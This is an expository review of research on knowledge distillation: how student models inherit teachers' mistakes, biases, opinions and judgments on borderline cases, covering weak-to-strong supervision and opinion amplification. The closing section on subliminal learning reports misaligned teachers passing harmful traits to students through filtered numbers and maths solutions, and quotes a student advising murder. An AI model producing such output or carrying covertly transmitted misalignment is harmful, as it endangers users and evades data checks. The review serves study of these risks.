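The clearest evidence that students inherit their teachers' judgments on individual cases comes from physics. Detectors at the Large Hadron Collider record narrow sprays of particles called jets, and physicists want to know what produced each one. In *How Far Can Foundation Models Be Distilled for Efficient Jet Tagging?*, Agarwal, Khare and Kumar (2026) trained small networks to separate jets made by top quarks from a background of ordinary jets. They matched each of six teachers with each of five student designs, making 30 pairs. As a control, they also trained each student by the same procedure without a teacher.

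The distilled students' training put 70% of the weight on the teacher's probabilities and 30% on the true labels. To test the models, the researchers set each one's threshold so that it accepted half of the real top jets, then looked at which background jets it accepted by mistake.

In all 30 pairs, the distilled student repeated more of its teacher's mistakes than the control student did. One teacher, a network called ParT, accepted about 510 background jets. A student with a standard transformer design accepted 329 of those (roughly 64%) without a teacher and 372 (73%) after distillation, so the teacher accounts for about nine percentage points. Most of the overlap was there without the teacher, presumably because almost any network misclassifies some of the same background jets.

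Agarwal and colleagues then looked at background jets on which two teachers disagreed. Students of the teacher that accepted a jet were more likely to accept it than students of the teacher that rejected it.

This design isolates inheritance by removing the other explanations for agreement. When a student and a teacher agree on a correct answer, both may have learned the truth. That does not explain a shared mistake, because training on the true labels pushed the student toward the correct answer. The control student accounts for jets that any network would misjudge. Comparing two teachers rules out a general side effect of distillation, because only the teacher's probabilities change.

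Distillation raised every student's overall accuracy, even though the students inherited some of their teachers' mistakes. With ParT as its teacher, the standard transformer picked up 43 of ParT's mistakes but stopped making 98 mistakes that ParT had not made. Someone who looked only at accuracy would not have noticed the inherited mistakes.

The researchers also sorted the jets into ten groups by the probability the teacher gave the correct class. In the groups where the teacher did best, all the students already agreed with it. In the other groups, distillation moved students towards the teacher. This usually helped, but not in the lowest group of top jets, about half of which the teacher misclassified as background. Control students did better than the teacher on these jets, and distillation pulled students towards the teacher's mistakes.

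This is consistent with the image experiments in which students were less confident than their teachers on uncertain items, because the comparisons are different. Suppose the teacher gives an answer a probability of 60%, the control student 30% and the distilled student 45%. The distilled student has moved halfway from the control student's confidence to the teacher's, but it is still less confident than the teacher.

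The lowest group also includes jets that the teacher misclassified with high confidence, as well as those it classified with low confidence, so it is not just a set of borderline cases. Every jet in the simulation has a true origin, even if the recorded particles do not reveal it. In that respect, an uncertain jet resembles a lock-picking request whose purpose is hidden rather than the dispute over what "facilitating" means.

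A student also needs enough capacity to inherit its teacher's judgments. Distillation brought the smallest standard transformer, with about 1,200 parameters, no closer to its teacher. At around 200,000 parameters, two students with different designs made almost the same predictions in every group after learning from the same teacher. Shared teachers could be one reason separately built models make similar errors.

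### Careful distinctions that students lose

A teacher may handle an unusual case well because its developers trained it to avoid a shortcut. For example, most photographs of waterbirds show water, so a classifier can learn to recognise the background instead of the bird, and then misclassify a duck in a forest. Cheng, Agarwal and Amiri (2025), in *Do Students Debias Like Teachers?*, tested whether a student keeps its teacher's resistance to such shortcuts. "Bias" in this study means reliance on a shortcut and has nothing to do with opinions.

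The researchers trained teachers with eight debiasing methods, and with ordinary training for comparison, on two image datasets and two text datasets. They then distilled each teacher into smaller students, and also trained the students with the same methods but no teacher. They tested every model on both familiar data and unusual examples on which the shortcut gives the wrong answer.

The students relied on shortcuts more than their teachers did. They generally agreed with their teachers on familiar data and often diverged on unusual examples, although the very smallest students showed the opposite pattern. Compared with the control students, distilled students did better on familiar data, where they needed the least help, and about the same on unusual examples.

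A larger teacher did not reliably help. For the smallest student, replacing a medium-sized teacher with a larger one widened the gap between familiar and unusual examples from 6.5 to 8.1 points under ordinary training. Students close to their teacher in size followed it better. Cheng and colleagues attribute the failures to the student's limited capacity and to the difficulty of training simultaneously on a debiasing objective and a teacher's outputs. Nagarajan and colleagues proved that weak patterns fade in linear models. The same effect would also predict such failures, because only a few training images require the model to distinguish a bird from its background.

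The unusual examples in these datasets have correct answers, so they are not borderline cases. But a careful exception to a safety rule also depends on a distinction that is rarely needed. These students lost some of their teachers' good judgment, and the jet-tagging students kept some of their teachers' mistakes, so a student may not inherit the better parts of its teacher's behaviour.

### When the student is stronger than the teacher

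Developers usually distil a large model into a smaller one. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI (2023) reversed this to study a problem they expected in the future, when people would have to supervise models more capable than themselves. They used a small model in place of the human supervisor, training it on true labels and then having it label new examples. They trained a much larger model on those labels, mistakes included. Finally, they trained another copy of the larger model on true labels to see how well it could do with perfect supervision.

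They summarised the outcome as the performance gap recovered:

(student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (accuracy with true labels − teacher's accuracy)

If the teacher is 60% accurate, the student 75%, and the copy trained on true labels 90%, the student has recovered half the gap, a score of 0.5. A score of 0 means the student is no more accurate than its teacher, and a score of 1 means the teacher's mistakes did not lower the student's accuracy.

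The models were from the GPT-4 family. On 22 language tasks, the strongest students often recovered more than half the gap. On chess puzzles, the results were good when teacher and student were close in size but poor when they were far apart. On reward modelling (predicting which of two chatbot answers people prefer), students usually recovered only about 10% of the gap.

A student that imitated its teacher perfectly would have been no more accurate than the teacher, so the students must have disagreed with their teachers on some examples. Burns and colleagues measured how often the two agreed. Agreement was high, often higher than the teacher's own accuracy, which means the students copied some mistakes. But larger students agreed with the teacher less and repeated fewer of its errors than smaller ones, even though they had more capacity to learn those errors and the training rewarded them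 for doing so.

The amount of training also mattered. When the student was much stronger than the teacher, its accuracy often rose at first and then fell before it had seen all the data once. On the language tasks, stopping at the best moment would have recovered another 15 percentage points of the gap. The student seems to have learned the task first and the teacher's particular errors later. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025) reach a compatible conclusion from theory in *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*: too much optimisation can make a strong student rely too heavily on weak labels. This suggests that two students of the same teacher could rule differently on borderline cases just because one trained for longer.

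Burns and colleagues also changed the loss to encourage disagreement. The new loss combines two terms:

loss = (1 − α) × (mismatch with the teacher's label) + α × (mismatch with the student's own answer, rounded to a firm yes or no)

The second term rewards the student for being confident in whatever answer it already favours, even when the teacher disagrees. With the smallest teacher and the largest student, adding this term raised the typical share of the gap recovered on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. The student agreed with the teacher less often, mainly because it copied fewer of the teacher's mistakes. For smaller students, the new loss worked slightly worse than ordinary training.

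This is often an improvement on a question with a right answer, but on a borderline case the same term makes it almost impossible for the student to keep a near-even split between answers. Suppose the teacher gives "permitted" 60%, α is one half, and the student rounds its own answer at 50%. The loss is then lowest at the average of the teacher's probability and the student's rounded answer. A student that starts at 55% rounds up to 100% and settles at 80%, more confident than the teacher. One that starts at 45% rounds down to 0% and settles at 30%, reversing the teacher's judgment. The two students started ten points apart and learned from the same teacher, but they end up fifty points apart.

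### What the student falls back on

Goel and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2025 with open-weight models, using four teachers of 1 to 3 billion parameters and three students of 7 to 9 billion on 15 of the same language tasks. They trained the students with the loss that rewards confidence. The students averaged 75.1% before training, and their teachers, which had already trained on the tasks, averaged 79.2%. After learning from the teachers' labels, the students averaged 82.5%, compared with 86.3% for copies trained on true labels. By these averages, the students recovered about 46% of the gap between their teachers and the copies trained on true labels, so the effect does not depend on OpenAI's models.

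To learn why some tasks produced larger gains than others, the researchers measured how similar each teacher and student were before training, using their index of agreement beyond chance. Students gained more on tasks where the two models made different mistakes, with a correlation of −0.85 between similarity and gain. Much of this correlation reflects differences in accuracy between teacher and student. After the researchers controlled for these differences, the correlation was −0.35, which is still statistically significant.

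Their most useful result for borderline cases concerns questions on which the teacher and the copy trained on true labels gave opposite answers. The copy's answers show roughly what the student would conclude without the teacher's errors. When the copy was right, the student was correct 71.9% of the time. When the teacher was right, the student was correct only 42.2% of the time, and because the tasks offer two answers, it gave the copy's wrong answer in the other 58% of cases. The student therefore more often gave the answer that its own abilities favoured, even when the teacher was right.

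Goel and colleagues note that this was more common on new questions than on those in the training data, where the student had the teacher's label to learn from. Most of the borderline requests a deployed model receives will be ones its teacher never labelled. If the pattern holds for them, the student's earlier training could determine many of its judgments.

In *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Moniri and Hassani (2025) use simple models to show several ways a student can outperform its teacher. In some models, the student is better protected against overfitting, or its built-in preferences suit the task better. In another, it learns the easy features from the teacher and relies on its own pretraining for hard features that the teacher cannot capture. This last mechanism seems especially relevant to borderline rulings, which often depend on fine distinctions, though the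 analysis assumes that a correct answer exists.

Pretraining also makes the judgments a student falls back on less neutral. Burns and colleagues warn that their strong models had already been trained on a lot of human-written text, which could make good human-level answers unusually easy to bring out. On a moral or political question, the same text could give the student a ready-made opinion that may be no better than the teacher's.

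### Correction or drift?

The evidence doesn't show that a stronger student will also improve its teacher's borderline rulings, because every measure of improvement in these studies relies on an answer key. The lock-picking example, with its teacher and three students, illustrates the problem. The teacher permits the request 60% of the time. Suppose a developer asks a panel of people for a ruling and treats the majority's answer as correct.

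| Student's share of "permitted" | Accuracy if most of the panel permits | Accuracy if most of the panel forbids |
|---|---|---|
| 60% (keep) | 60% | 40% |
| 85% (sharpen) | 85% | 15% |
| 40% (drift) | 40% | 60% |

Sharpening looks like a gain of 25 percentage points over the teacher if most of the panel permits the request, and drift looks like a gain of 20 points if most of the panel forbids it. When a panel splits 51–49, either result could occur depending on who was on the panel. A student that reproduced its teacher exactly would show no gain in either case.

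Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, prove a related point about questions that do have answers. In their example, the value to be predicted depends on three independent coin flips, u, z and v, each worth +1 or −1. The teacher predicts 2u + z + v. The student can represent u and z but not v, so it learns 2u + z. The example considers two possible truths, ½u + v and its opposite, −½u − v.

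| Mean squared error | Truth is ½u + v | Truth is −½u − v |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 3.25 | 11.25 |
| Student | 4.25 | 8.25 |

The teacher's predictions are the same in both cases, and so are the student's, but dropping v makes the student worse if the first truth holds and better if the second does. A researcher can't distinguish the two cases with unlabelled examples, however many there are, and needs at least some true labels to tell whether the student's disagreement with the teacher is a correction or a new error. Li and Cai show that a fairly small number can be enough. On a borderline case, a developer can get such labels only by deciding whose judgment counts as true.

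Some methods for improving students make that decision implicitly. *Cognitive-Uncertainty Guided Knowledge Distillation for Accurate Classification of Student Misconceptions* (2026) describes a system that identifies the misunderstanding behind a pupil's wrong answer. In one example, the teacher model gives 53% to one label and 43% to another, and the human annotator chose the second. The method gives the human label more weight in such borderline cases, to sharpen the student model's boundary between labels. This is sensible if the annotator was right, but if the pupil's explanation fits both labels, the student model learns a certainty that neither the teacher nor the evidence supports.

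*Trust Functions* (2026) trains a predictor to estimate, from the teacher's internal activations, whether each of the teacher's labels is correct. The student then learns only from the labels the predictor rates as likely to be correct. On factual questions, mathematics and chess puzzles, this worked nearly as well as training on true labels, and sometimes better. Applied to safety rulings, a filter of this kind might well remove the doubtful cases, because correctness is hard to predict where competent judges disagree. The student's rulings on those cases would then depend only on its existing tendencies and whatever it could infer from the clear cases.

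Of the tasks in Burns and colleagues' study, reward modelling comes closest to borderline judgment, since people often disagree about which of two answers is better. The low score on this task is consistent with strong students inheriting a weak teacher's preferences more faithfully than its factual errors, but doesn't establish it, because the score measures accuracy. A student that copied its teacher would get the same low score as one that replaced the teacher's mistakes with an equal number of its own. Students and teachers agreed often on this task, which points towards copying, though some of that agreement must come from answer pairs that nearly everyone would rank the same way.

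The two-teacher comparison from jet tagging could distinguish these possibilities without an answer key. One copy of a strong student would learn from a permissive weak teacher, and another copy from a strict weak teacher. If both copies gave the same ruling on a new request, that ruling would have come from the student's own leanings. If their rulings differed in the same direction as their teachers' rulings, the copies would have inherited the difference.

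## Contested opinions: amplification in training and transfer to students

A strong student's preferences are hard to study with an answer key, but survey questions don't need one. Large groups of people give opposite answers to these questions, so researchers can mix the answers in known proportions and compare a model's opinions with the mixture. Liu and colleagues did this in October 2026, then used the resulting models as teachers.

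### A training corpus with a known split

The questions came from OpinionQA, a set of 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research Center surveys of American adults. Liu and colleagues used the 200 questions that divide Democrats from Republicans, 156 that divide college graduates from people with at most a high-school education, and 104 that divide evangelical Protestants from everyone else. On each question, the two groups' most common answers fall on opposite sides of the scale's midpoint.

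The researchers used half of the questions in each set for training. A language model reworded each of these questions in 25 ways, and the researchers attached one group's majority answer to each version. They varied the first group's share of the answers from 0% to 100% in steps of ten points, making eleven corpora. They held out the other half of the questions to test whether a learned leaning spreads to new questions.

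They trained three base models of 7 to 8 billion parameters along five paths. Every path begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on the corpus. One path stops there, and the others add one or both of two further methods:

- In direct preference optimisation (DPO), the model sees both groups' answers to a question, with one marked as better. Training raises the odds of the better answer, measured against a frozen copy of the model.
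- In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the model writes eight answers to the same question and a rule scores them. Training makes an answer more likely if it scored above the average of the eight.

For GRPO, the researchers drew the rewarded answer at random each time. With a 70–30 mixture, they rewarded the first group's answer 70% of the time. In the main experiment, all stages before the last used a balanced corpus, so any imbalance came from the last stage.

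### How far the models exaggerated the split

The agreement score counts only answers that match one of the two majorities, and amplification is how many percentage points more lopsided the score is than the corpus. For example, a model trained on a corpus with 70% Democratic answers might give the Democrats' majority answer to 81 of 100 questions, the Republicans' to 9, and some other answer to 10. Its agreement score is 81/90, or 90%, so its amplification is 20 points out of a possible 30. A model that scored 65% would have an amplification of −5 points, although it would still lean Democratic.

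The table averages the published scores over the three models and three pairs of groups. It covers the eight corpora that were neither balanced nor entirely one-sided. The highest possible average for these corpora is 25 points.

| Training path | Amplification, covered questions | Amplification, new questions |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | +15.4 | −5.0 |
| SFT, then DPO | +16.5 | −6.6 |
| SFT, then GRPO | +8.9 | −7.7 |
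| SFT, then DPO, then GRPO | +4.4 | −10.3 |
| SFT, then GRPO, then DPO | +12.9 | −8.8 |

All five paths amplified the imbalance on questions that the training covered. Of the 45 combinations of path, model and pair of groups, only one had a negative average. The effect remained with up to five times as many ordinary exam questions added to the SFT corpus, and when training started from instruction-trained models.

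On new questions, the models' opinions still moved with the corpus, but they moved less. Most of the movement came as the first group's share rose from 30% to 70%, and then the opinions levelled off. The training data's lean therefore partly carried over, and the negative scores in the table mean only that the models leaned less than the data did.

Reasoning before answering also reduced amplification. For this version, GPT-5.4 wrote a short chain of reasoning to support the assigned answer in each SFT and DPO example. The trained models' agreement scores on covered questions then followed the proportions in the corpus fairly closely. Once a model had written its reasoning, though, it was nearly certain of its answer. The test used only one chain of reasoning per question, so it can't show whether a model would have reached the opposite answer on a second attempt.

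### Amplified scores and sharpened judgments

Much of the amplification after SFT could arise without any sharpening of individual judgments. The agreement score counts only the model's most likely answer, so a model that learned an exact 70–30 split on every question would score 100% agreement with the first group.

Each question has 25 versions, so if the labels in a 60–40 corpus fall on them at random, the larger group's answer will be the more common one for about 85% of questions. A model that picked each question's most common label would score about 85%. Llama-3.1-8B scored 72% after SFT on the corpus with 60% Democratic answers, which is amplification by the study's definition but less than picking the most common label would produce.

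Because of this problem, Liu and colleagues repeated the analysis with the models' full probabilities. Their second score measures how much closer a model's distribution of answers is to one group's than to the other's. Amplification persisted, but it was smaller for every path and fell most for SFT.

This second score doesn't establish amplification either, because the two groups often have similar distributions. If one group splits 55–45 on a question and the other 45–55, a model at 70–30 is 15 points from the first group and 25 from the second. The difference of 10 points equals the distance between the groups, so the model gets the maximum score of 100%. A model that exactly reproduces the 70–30 split in its training corpus could thus show 30 points of amplification on this measure too.

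The models' confidence, measured from 0 (all options equally likely) to 1 (certain), is more informative. After SFT on a balanced corpus, average confidence was below 0.25, as expected if the models had learned that the answers were divided. It was about 0.7 after SFT and then DPO on balanced corpora, and over 0.9 after SFT, DPO and GRPO. All these models had agreement scores near 50%, so the confident ones must have strongly favored one group's answers on some questions and the other group's on the rest. Such a model would give a one-sided ruling on a single borderline case, even though its overall score looks balanced.

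The DPO loss helps to explain this. Let d be the change in the log-odds between the two answers, relative to the frozen copy. For a 70–30 corpus, the average loss is

−0.7 log σ(βd) − 0.3 log σ(−βd),

where σ converts log-odds back into a probability and β is a constant that the researchers set to 0.1. The loss is lowest when σ(βd) = 0.7. That requires βd = log(0.7/0.3) = 0.847, so d = 8.47. A model that starts at 50–50 would end at odds of about 4,800 to 1. Real training can stop well short of this optimum, but it moves in that direction. SFT on the same corpus would have its optimum at 70–30.

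GRPO also favours one-sided answers. If the model gives the first group's answer with probability q, its expected reward is 0.7q + 0.3(1 − q), or 0.3 + 0.4q, which is highest when q is 1. Yet the two paths that ended in GRPO amplified least. Liu and colleagues suggest that the training signal fades as the model becomes more certain. When all eight sampled answers give the same option, their rewards are nearly equal, which leaves GRPO little difference to learn from. The model is already confident after DPO, which would explain why adding GRPO to that path changed so little.

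When the researchers listed the answer options in reverse order, the agreement score usually moved in the opposite direction to the corpus. The models had evidently learned, at least in part, which option number to give rather than an opinion. Some of what the study measures on covered questions is therefore this habit, and the results might be different for real rulings on borderline requests, which a model writes out in words.

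### Undoing a leaning

Developers often train a student further after distillation, which might remove a leaning it picked up from the teacher. To see which methods do this, Liu and colleagues took eleven versions of Llama-3.1-8B whose agreement with Democrats ranged from 0% to 99% and trained each on every mixture.

In a second round of SFT, a model's agreement score crossed 50% when the new corpus contained between 40% and 60% Democratic answers, regardless of its starting point. Under DPO, a balanced corpus left the models close to where they had started, and overcoming the strongest leanings required a clear majority of opposing answers.

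This result follows from the DPO loss. With a balanced corpus, the optimum is d = 0, meaning no change. A model that leans 95–5 has log-odds of 2.94. To bring it back to even, a developer needs a corpus with a tenth of those log-odds in the other direction, or about 57% opposing answers. For a model at 99.9%, the figure is about 67%.

Some models never returned to an even balance through GRPO, whatever the mixture. If a model always samples the same answer, the reward rule has no alternative to reinforce. Similarly, on-policy distillation does little to move a student towards an answer it almost never tries. The path that combined SFT, DPO and GRPO amplified leanings the least, but it also failed most often to restore balance. It failed for four of the eleven Llama models, five of the Qwen models and eight of the OLMo models.

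Two models with the same score can also differ in how easily their opinions change. In another test, the researchers halved the weight changes from the last of two training stages. Models that leaned Republican after the first stage and Democratic after the second switched 59% of their Democratic answers back to Republican ones, compared with 1% for models that leaned Democratic after both stages. A student's newly acquired leaning could be just as easy to reverse, so an evaluation at the end of distillation may not predict its judgments after later training.

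### Opposed teachers and ordinary questions

In the distillation experiment, the students saw no opinion questions at all. For each pair of groups and each training path, Liu and colleagues chose two versions of Llama-3.1-8B with opposite leanings. On party, for instance, the SFT teachers agreed with Democrats on 72% and 26% of the covered questions. Each teacher answered 5,000 questions from each of three standard task sets:

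- WinoGrande, where the model fills a blank in a sentence with one of two nouns
- MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions
- GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems with worked solutions

The researchers trained three smaller models as students on these answers: Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo-2-1B. Each student was trained on one teacher's answers to one task set, so there were 270 students, or 45 opposed pairs per model. The researchers then asked the students the survey questions and calculated the difference in agreement scores within each pair. A positive gap means the students differed in the same direction as their teachers.

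| Model | Average gap, questions covered in the teacher's training | Average gap, other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Teachers | 62.8 points | 29.2 points |
| OLMo-2-1B students | 5.6 | 3.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B students | 3.6 | 3.8 |
| Qwen3-1.7B students | 1.5 | 1.0 |

The average gap was positive for every student model, task set, training path and pair of groups, but it was small. On the covered questions, the students reproduced between 2% and 9% of the distance between their teachers. A gap of 3.6 points means that two students with opposed teachers differ on about four of 100 answers.

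Comparing students of opposed teachers removes side effects that all students share, as in Tang and Yen's study of harm avoidance. However, the gap between two students doesn't show how far either one moved. Liu and colleagues used their neutral teachers only to compare answer patterns and reported no students trained on them, so one student might have moved the whole 3.6 points and the other not at all.

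Random variation is another concern. When the researchers repeated the opinion training with different random seeds, agreement scores typically varied by 1 to 8 points, depending on the model and path. If the distilled students vary as much, a single pair provides almost no evidence, and the result depends on the averages over many pairs.

Some of the gap may also come from a habit of favoring certain option numbers. The opposed teachers differed by up to 65 points in how often they answered "1" on WinoGrande, where they did little better than chance. A student that picked up such a habit would give different survey answers without having learned anything about politics or religion. Liu and colleagues reply that students also diverged after training on MMLU, which uses letters, and on GSM8K, which uses written solutions, so option numbers probably don't explain the whole effect. Testing the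 students with the options in reverse order would show how much of the gap remains.

Distillation from teachers that solved only 40.9% of the arithmetic problems reduced Qwen3-1.7B's own accuracy from 68.9% to an average of 29.6%, yet its opinion gap was only 1.5 points. The other two students' average accuracy changed by at most about 8 points on any task set. The small opinion gaps are somewhat reassuring for a developer who uses a slightly opinionated teacher to label homework problems, but not for one whose teacher labels contested questions directly, because there the student trains on the rulings themselves. How arithmetic solutions can carry an opinion at all is a question for research on subliminal learning, the transfer of traits through seemingly unrelated data.

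### Which training stage sets a stance

If a developer trains a student on a teacher's written answers and later applies preference optimisation, either stage could determine the student's views. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) tracked models' stances throughout training to separate the effects of the two stages. The researchers asked 550 questions on 11 topics, such as immigration and abortion, and had each model write five free-form answers to each question. GPT-4o classified every answer as supporting, neutral or opposing. Two of the researchers checked 100 of these classifications and agreed with 92% of them.

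The SFT comparison used two popular datasets, neither of which is meant to teach opinions. WildChat contains real users' conversations with GPT-3.5, so a model trained on it is in effect GPT-3.5's student. About 72% of the relevant answers in WildChat were neutral. Alpaca is a set of synthetic instructions and answers, and 67% of its relevant answers were supportive.

The models' answers came to reflect the dataset they were trained on. On immigration, training Llama-3-3B on WildChat raised its share of neutral answers by 38 percentage points, with most of the change in the first tenth of training. Training the same model on Alpaca raised its share of supportive answers by 15 points and barely changed the neutral share.

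Bhatia and colleagues then applied DPO and two other preference methods, using two common preference datasets. They describe the resulting changes as minimal, which is a little too strong, since one method increased support on climate change by 27 points, though most changes were much smaller. The main reason appears to be that the better and worse answers in these datasets usually take the same stance and differ in length, tone or style, so the comparisons contain little information about which opinion to hold.

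To test this explanation, the team generated opposing answers to 9,453 prompts and marked one side as better. Training on this data with DPO raised Llama-3-3B's support for immigration by 53 points when the supportive answers were marked as better, but moved the model only partway toward opposition when the opposing answers were. PPO, an older reinforcement-learning method that penalises departures from the starting model, left the stance almost unchanged in both cases.

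These findings fit those of Liu and colleagues, whose preference pairs always contained two opposed answers and so gave DPO a clear contrast to learn from. In both studies, DPO adjusted a model's existing leaning, while SFT could replace it. Distillation on written answers uses SFT, the more powerful of the two methods, at least with the datasets developers commonly use. A student's stance on contested questions may therefore depend heavily on which model wrote its first example answers.

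The WildChat result also shows that a student can inherit a refusal to take sides. A test for partisan opinions alone would not detect neutrality that a student learned from GPT-3.5. But neutrality is also a judgment about how to handle a contested question, and some users would want a direct answer.

### When the student moves the other way

In *Understanding and Mitigating Bias Inheritance in LLM-based Data Augmentation on Downstream Tasks*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that a student doesn't always move in the direction of its training data. They mostly studied models that learn from their own output. They had a model generate text under prompts designed to bring out gender or cultural bias, mixed this text with human-written data, and trained the same model on the mixture. The generated text made up 0% to 50% of the data.

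The Llama-3.1-8B models became better at identifying men's professions from their biographies and worse at identifying women's, whatever the type or amount of biased text. The salaries they recommended rose for both sexes, but generally more for men. Recommending a salary is close to a borderline judgment, because a biography doesn't determine a correct amount.

The team then ran a larger version with GPT-4o-mini and 89,600 biographies, half of which they replaced with biased text. This time the model recommended lower salaries for men and higher salaries for women, and it recommended more women for jobs. Li and colleagues suspect that OpenAI's earlier training had made GPT-4o-mini more sensitive to gender bias, so the biased text pushed its recommendations the other way. They did not test this explanation, and the two experiments differed in size. Still, the result is a reason not to predict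 a student's judgments from its training data alone. Burns and colleagues' strong students also relied on what they had learned earlier, though on questions with correct answers.

Training on synthetic text does not always increase bias. *Hidden Threat in Synthetic Data* (Cho, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tests models with questions that don't contain enough information to identify the right person, so the correct answer is "unknown". The bias score rises when a model picks the stereotyped person instead. After Llama-3.1-8B trained on stories or code from an unmodified teacher, its score fell by between 3.4 and 7.9 points. In the plainest control, where it trained on creative writing from an unmodified teacher with no special prompt, the score rose by 0.9 points, which is practically no change. The evidence that ordinary synthetic text did no harm is therefore stronger than the evidence that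 it reduces bias.

### One reader for every principle

A teacher can also pass on its judgments by interpreting rules. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2026) compares models that apply written principles with judges who apply the law. In standard training from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, and a reward model learns to predict their choices. The main model then trains to earn a high predicted reward. In Constitutional AI, a form of AI feedback, a second model compares the answers, so it decides what the human-written principles mean in each case.

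In clear cases, it hardly matters whether people or a model compare the answers. The lock-picking request is less clear, because a principle against facilitating crime doesn't settle whether giving instructions is better than declining. Ten human annotators might split six to four, while a single model might choose the same answer 19 times out of 20 because it applies the same reading of the principle every time. The model's labels would then mostly hide the disagreement among competent readers that the human labels record.

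AI feedback may narrow the meaning of a rule. If one model labels every example, the student model is trained only on the labeler's first reading of a word like "facilitating", and collecting more labels from the same model won't restore the other readings. Courts avoid some of this narrowing because many judges apply the same law to different facts. Caputo says a legal rule acquires its full meaning by being applied to diverse cases, and that judges turn to considerations such as justice and policy when precedent supports several readings.

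The reply is that consistency makes behaviour easier to control. According to Caputo, the researchers who developed Constitutional AI argue that a developer can change the principles and let the change spread through the system, instead of collecting tens of thousands of new human labels. Human annotators are not a neutral alternative, because their own preferences shape the model. Another argument for consistency is fairness, since two people who make the same request should get the same ruling.

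Both sides have a point, and the disagreement depends largely on whether the developer knows that a case is borderline. He et al. found that rewriting ambiguous rules made a panel of models more consistent, so a developer who has noticed the lock-picking problem can fix it by editing the text. But a single consistent model produces no disagreement to alert anyone to the problem, whereas a panel of different models would, with some loss of consistency.

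The models on He and colleagues' panel interpreted the same rules differently, so the choice of labelling model affects the student's training data. Liu and colleagues' results suggest that a student trained on a divided panel's labels may not preserve the division. Their GRPO training rewarded each side's answer in fixed proportions, like a panel that never agrees, yet on covered questions the models became more one-sided than the labels. The DPO calculation gives a similar result. With β at 0.1, the optimal student for labels split 60–40 is split about 98–2. Some of the narrowing that critics attribute to using a single labelling model could therefore come from preference training itself.

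Bhatia and colleagues used one preference dataset scored by models, UltraFeedback, and one labeled by humans, HH-RLHF. On abortion, the topic for which they plotted both, stances stayed largely stable with either dataset. This is a weak test because the paired answers rarely took opposite stances. A stronger test would have a single model and a human panel label the same borderline pairs using the same principle, train one student on each set of labels, and compare the two students' judgments on new cases.

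### What survey majorities can show

Surveys measure how people divide on a question before any model answers it. Researchers can then tell whether training preserves that split and whether a teacher's leaning passes to a student. Unlike in the studies of graders and classifiers, they do not have to decide who is right.

But a majority answer is a crude summary of a group. If 51% of one group supports a policy and 49% of the other does, the two groups have opposite majorities but nearly identical opinions. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that many of their questions are like this. Each group is split almost evenly on such a question, but the training data contains only one answer per group. A model that always sides with a group's majority therefore represents almost half of that group badly on these questions, even as its agreement score improves.

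The survey questions also differ from vague cases. Democrats and Republicans who disagree about a policy mostly understand the question in the same way, whereas people who disagree about what counts as "facilitating" a crime may share all their values. A model could easily treat the two kinds of question differently, and data on party majorities can't show whether it does.

The agreement score also discards answers that match neither majority. These were about 8% to 19% of answers on new questions, depending on the training path, the model and the pair of groups. Discarding them is a reasonable simplification for a survey, but on a vague request they could include the best answers, such as asking why the person wants to know or saying that the rule doesn't settle the matter. Bhatia and colleagues' neutral category includes such answers, though it doesn't separate a thoughtful "it depends"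 from a refusal to engage.

Liu and colleagues' method would work on vague cases with different data. Two panels could rule on the same requests, one using a narrow definition of "facilitating" and the other a broad one, and researchers could mix their rulings in eleven proportions as before. They would need to keep "ask first" as a third possible ruling and sample each model many times on each request. The results would show whether a student model keeps a 70–30 split over the meaning of a word, which surveys of party opinion can't measure.

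## Subliminal learning: traits passed on through unrelated data

Training a student model on a teacher model's arithmetic solutions can shift the student's opinions, because whatever a model writes contains traces of that model. *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated this effect, which it called subliminal learning, with a teacher that preferred owls but wrote only numbers. A student trained on those numbers came to prefer owls too.

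### The owl experiment

The teacher and student started as copies of the same model, GPT-4.1 nano. The researchers used a system prompt, an instruction that a model reads before the user's message, to tell the teacher that it loved owls. They then asked it to continue short lists of numbers and kept only the replies that matched a strict format, so the training data contained numbers and no words. They fine-tuned the student on these replies, without the system prompt, and asked it 50 questions about its favourite animal.

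Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026) reports that the student named the teacher's favourite animal more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% for a control student trained on numbers from a teacher with no favourite. The effect also appeared with other animals and with trees.

Some trace of owls might have slipped through the filter, so Cloud and colleagues read many of the replies, asked language models to classify them, and put replies into a model's prompt instead of training it on them. None of these methods reliably revealed the trait. In another check, quoted in a comment on *It's Owl in the Numbers*, they shuffled the numbers, and transfer fell sharply even when each number stayed within its own reply. The student had therefore learned mostly from the order of the numbers, and much less from which numbers appeared.

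The researchers repeated the experiment with a misaligned teacher, which they had fine-tuned to be broadly harmful. This time they also removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666 and 911, Scientific American reports. The students still gave more harmful answers than the control students. One told a user who was tired of their husband that "the best solution is to murder him in his sleep", which Live Science used in the title of its 2026 article, *'The best solution is to murder him in his sleep'*.

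Traits also passed through code and worked solutions to mathematics problems, which far more developers use to train models than lists of numbers. Cloud and colleagues kept only those of the misaligned teacher's mathematics solutions that reached the correct answer and contained no harmful reasoning. The student still became misaligned, while students of aligned teachers did not.

Transfer mostly failed between different base models. Numbers from a GPT-4.1 nano teacher changed another copy of GPT-4.1 nano but had no such effect on Qwen2.5. This suggests that the numbers did not contain hints about owls that any model could use. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o did affect each other, probably because OpenAI built both from the same earlier network.

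The 2026 version in Nature, *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, loosens the condition slightly, requiring the base models to be the same or "behaviourally matched". According to DAIR.AI's summary, *Subliminal Learning*, the Nature version adds an experiment on handwritten digits in which a trait passed between networks with different starting weights.

### Why shared weights matter

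Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that helps explain the role of the base model. In the theorem, a teacher and a student start with the same weights. Training moves the teacher's weights a small distance in a direction d, the one that most quickly increases its preference for owls. The student then takes one small training step towards the teacher's outputs on an unrelated input, such as a request for numbers.

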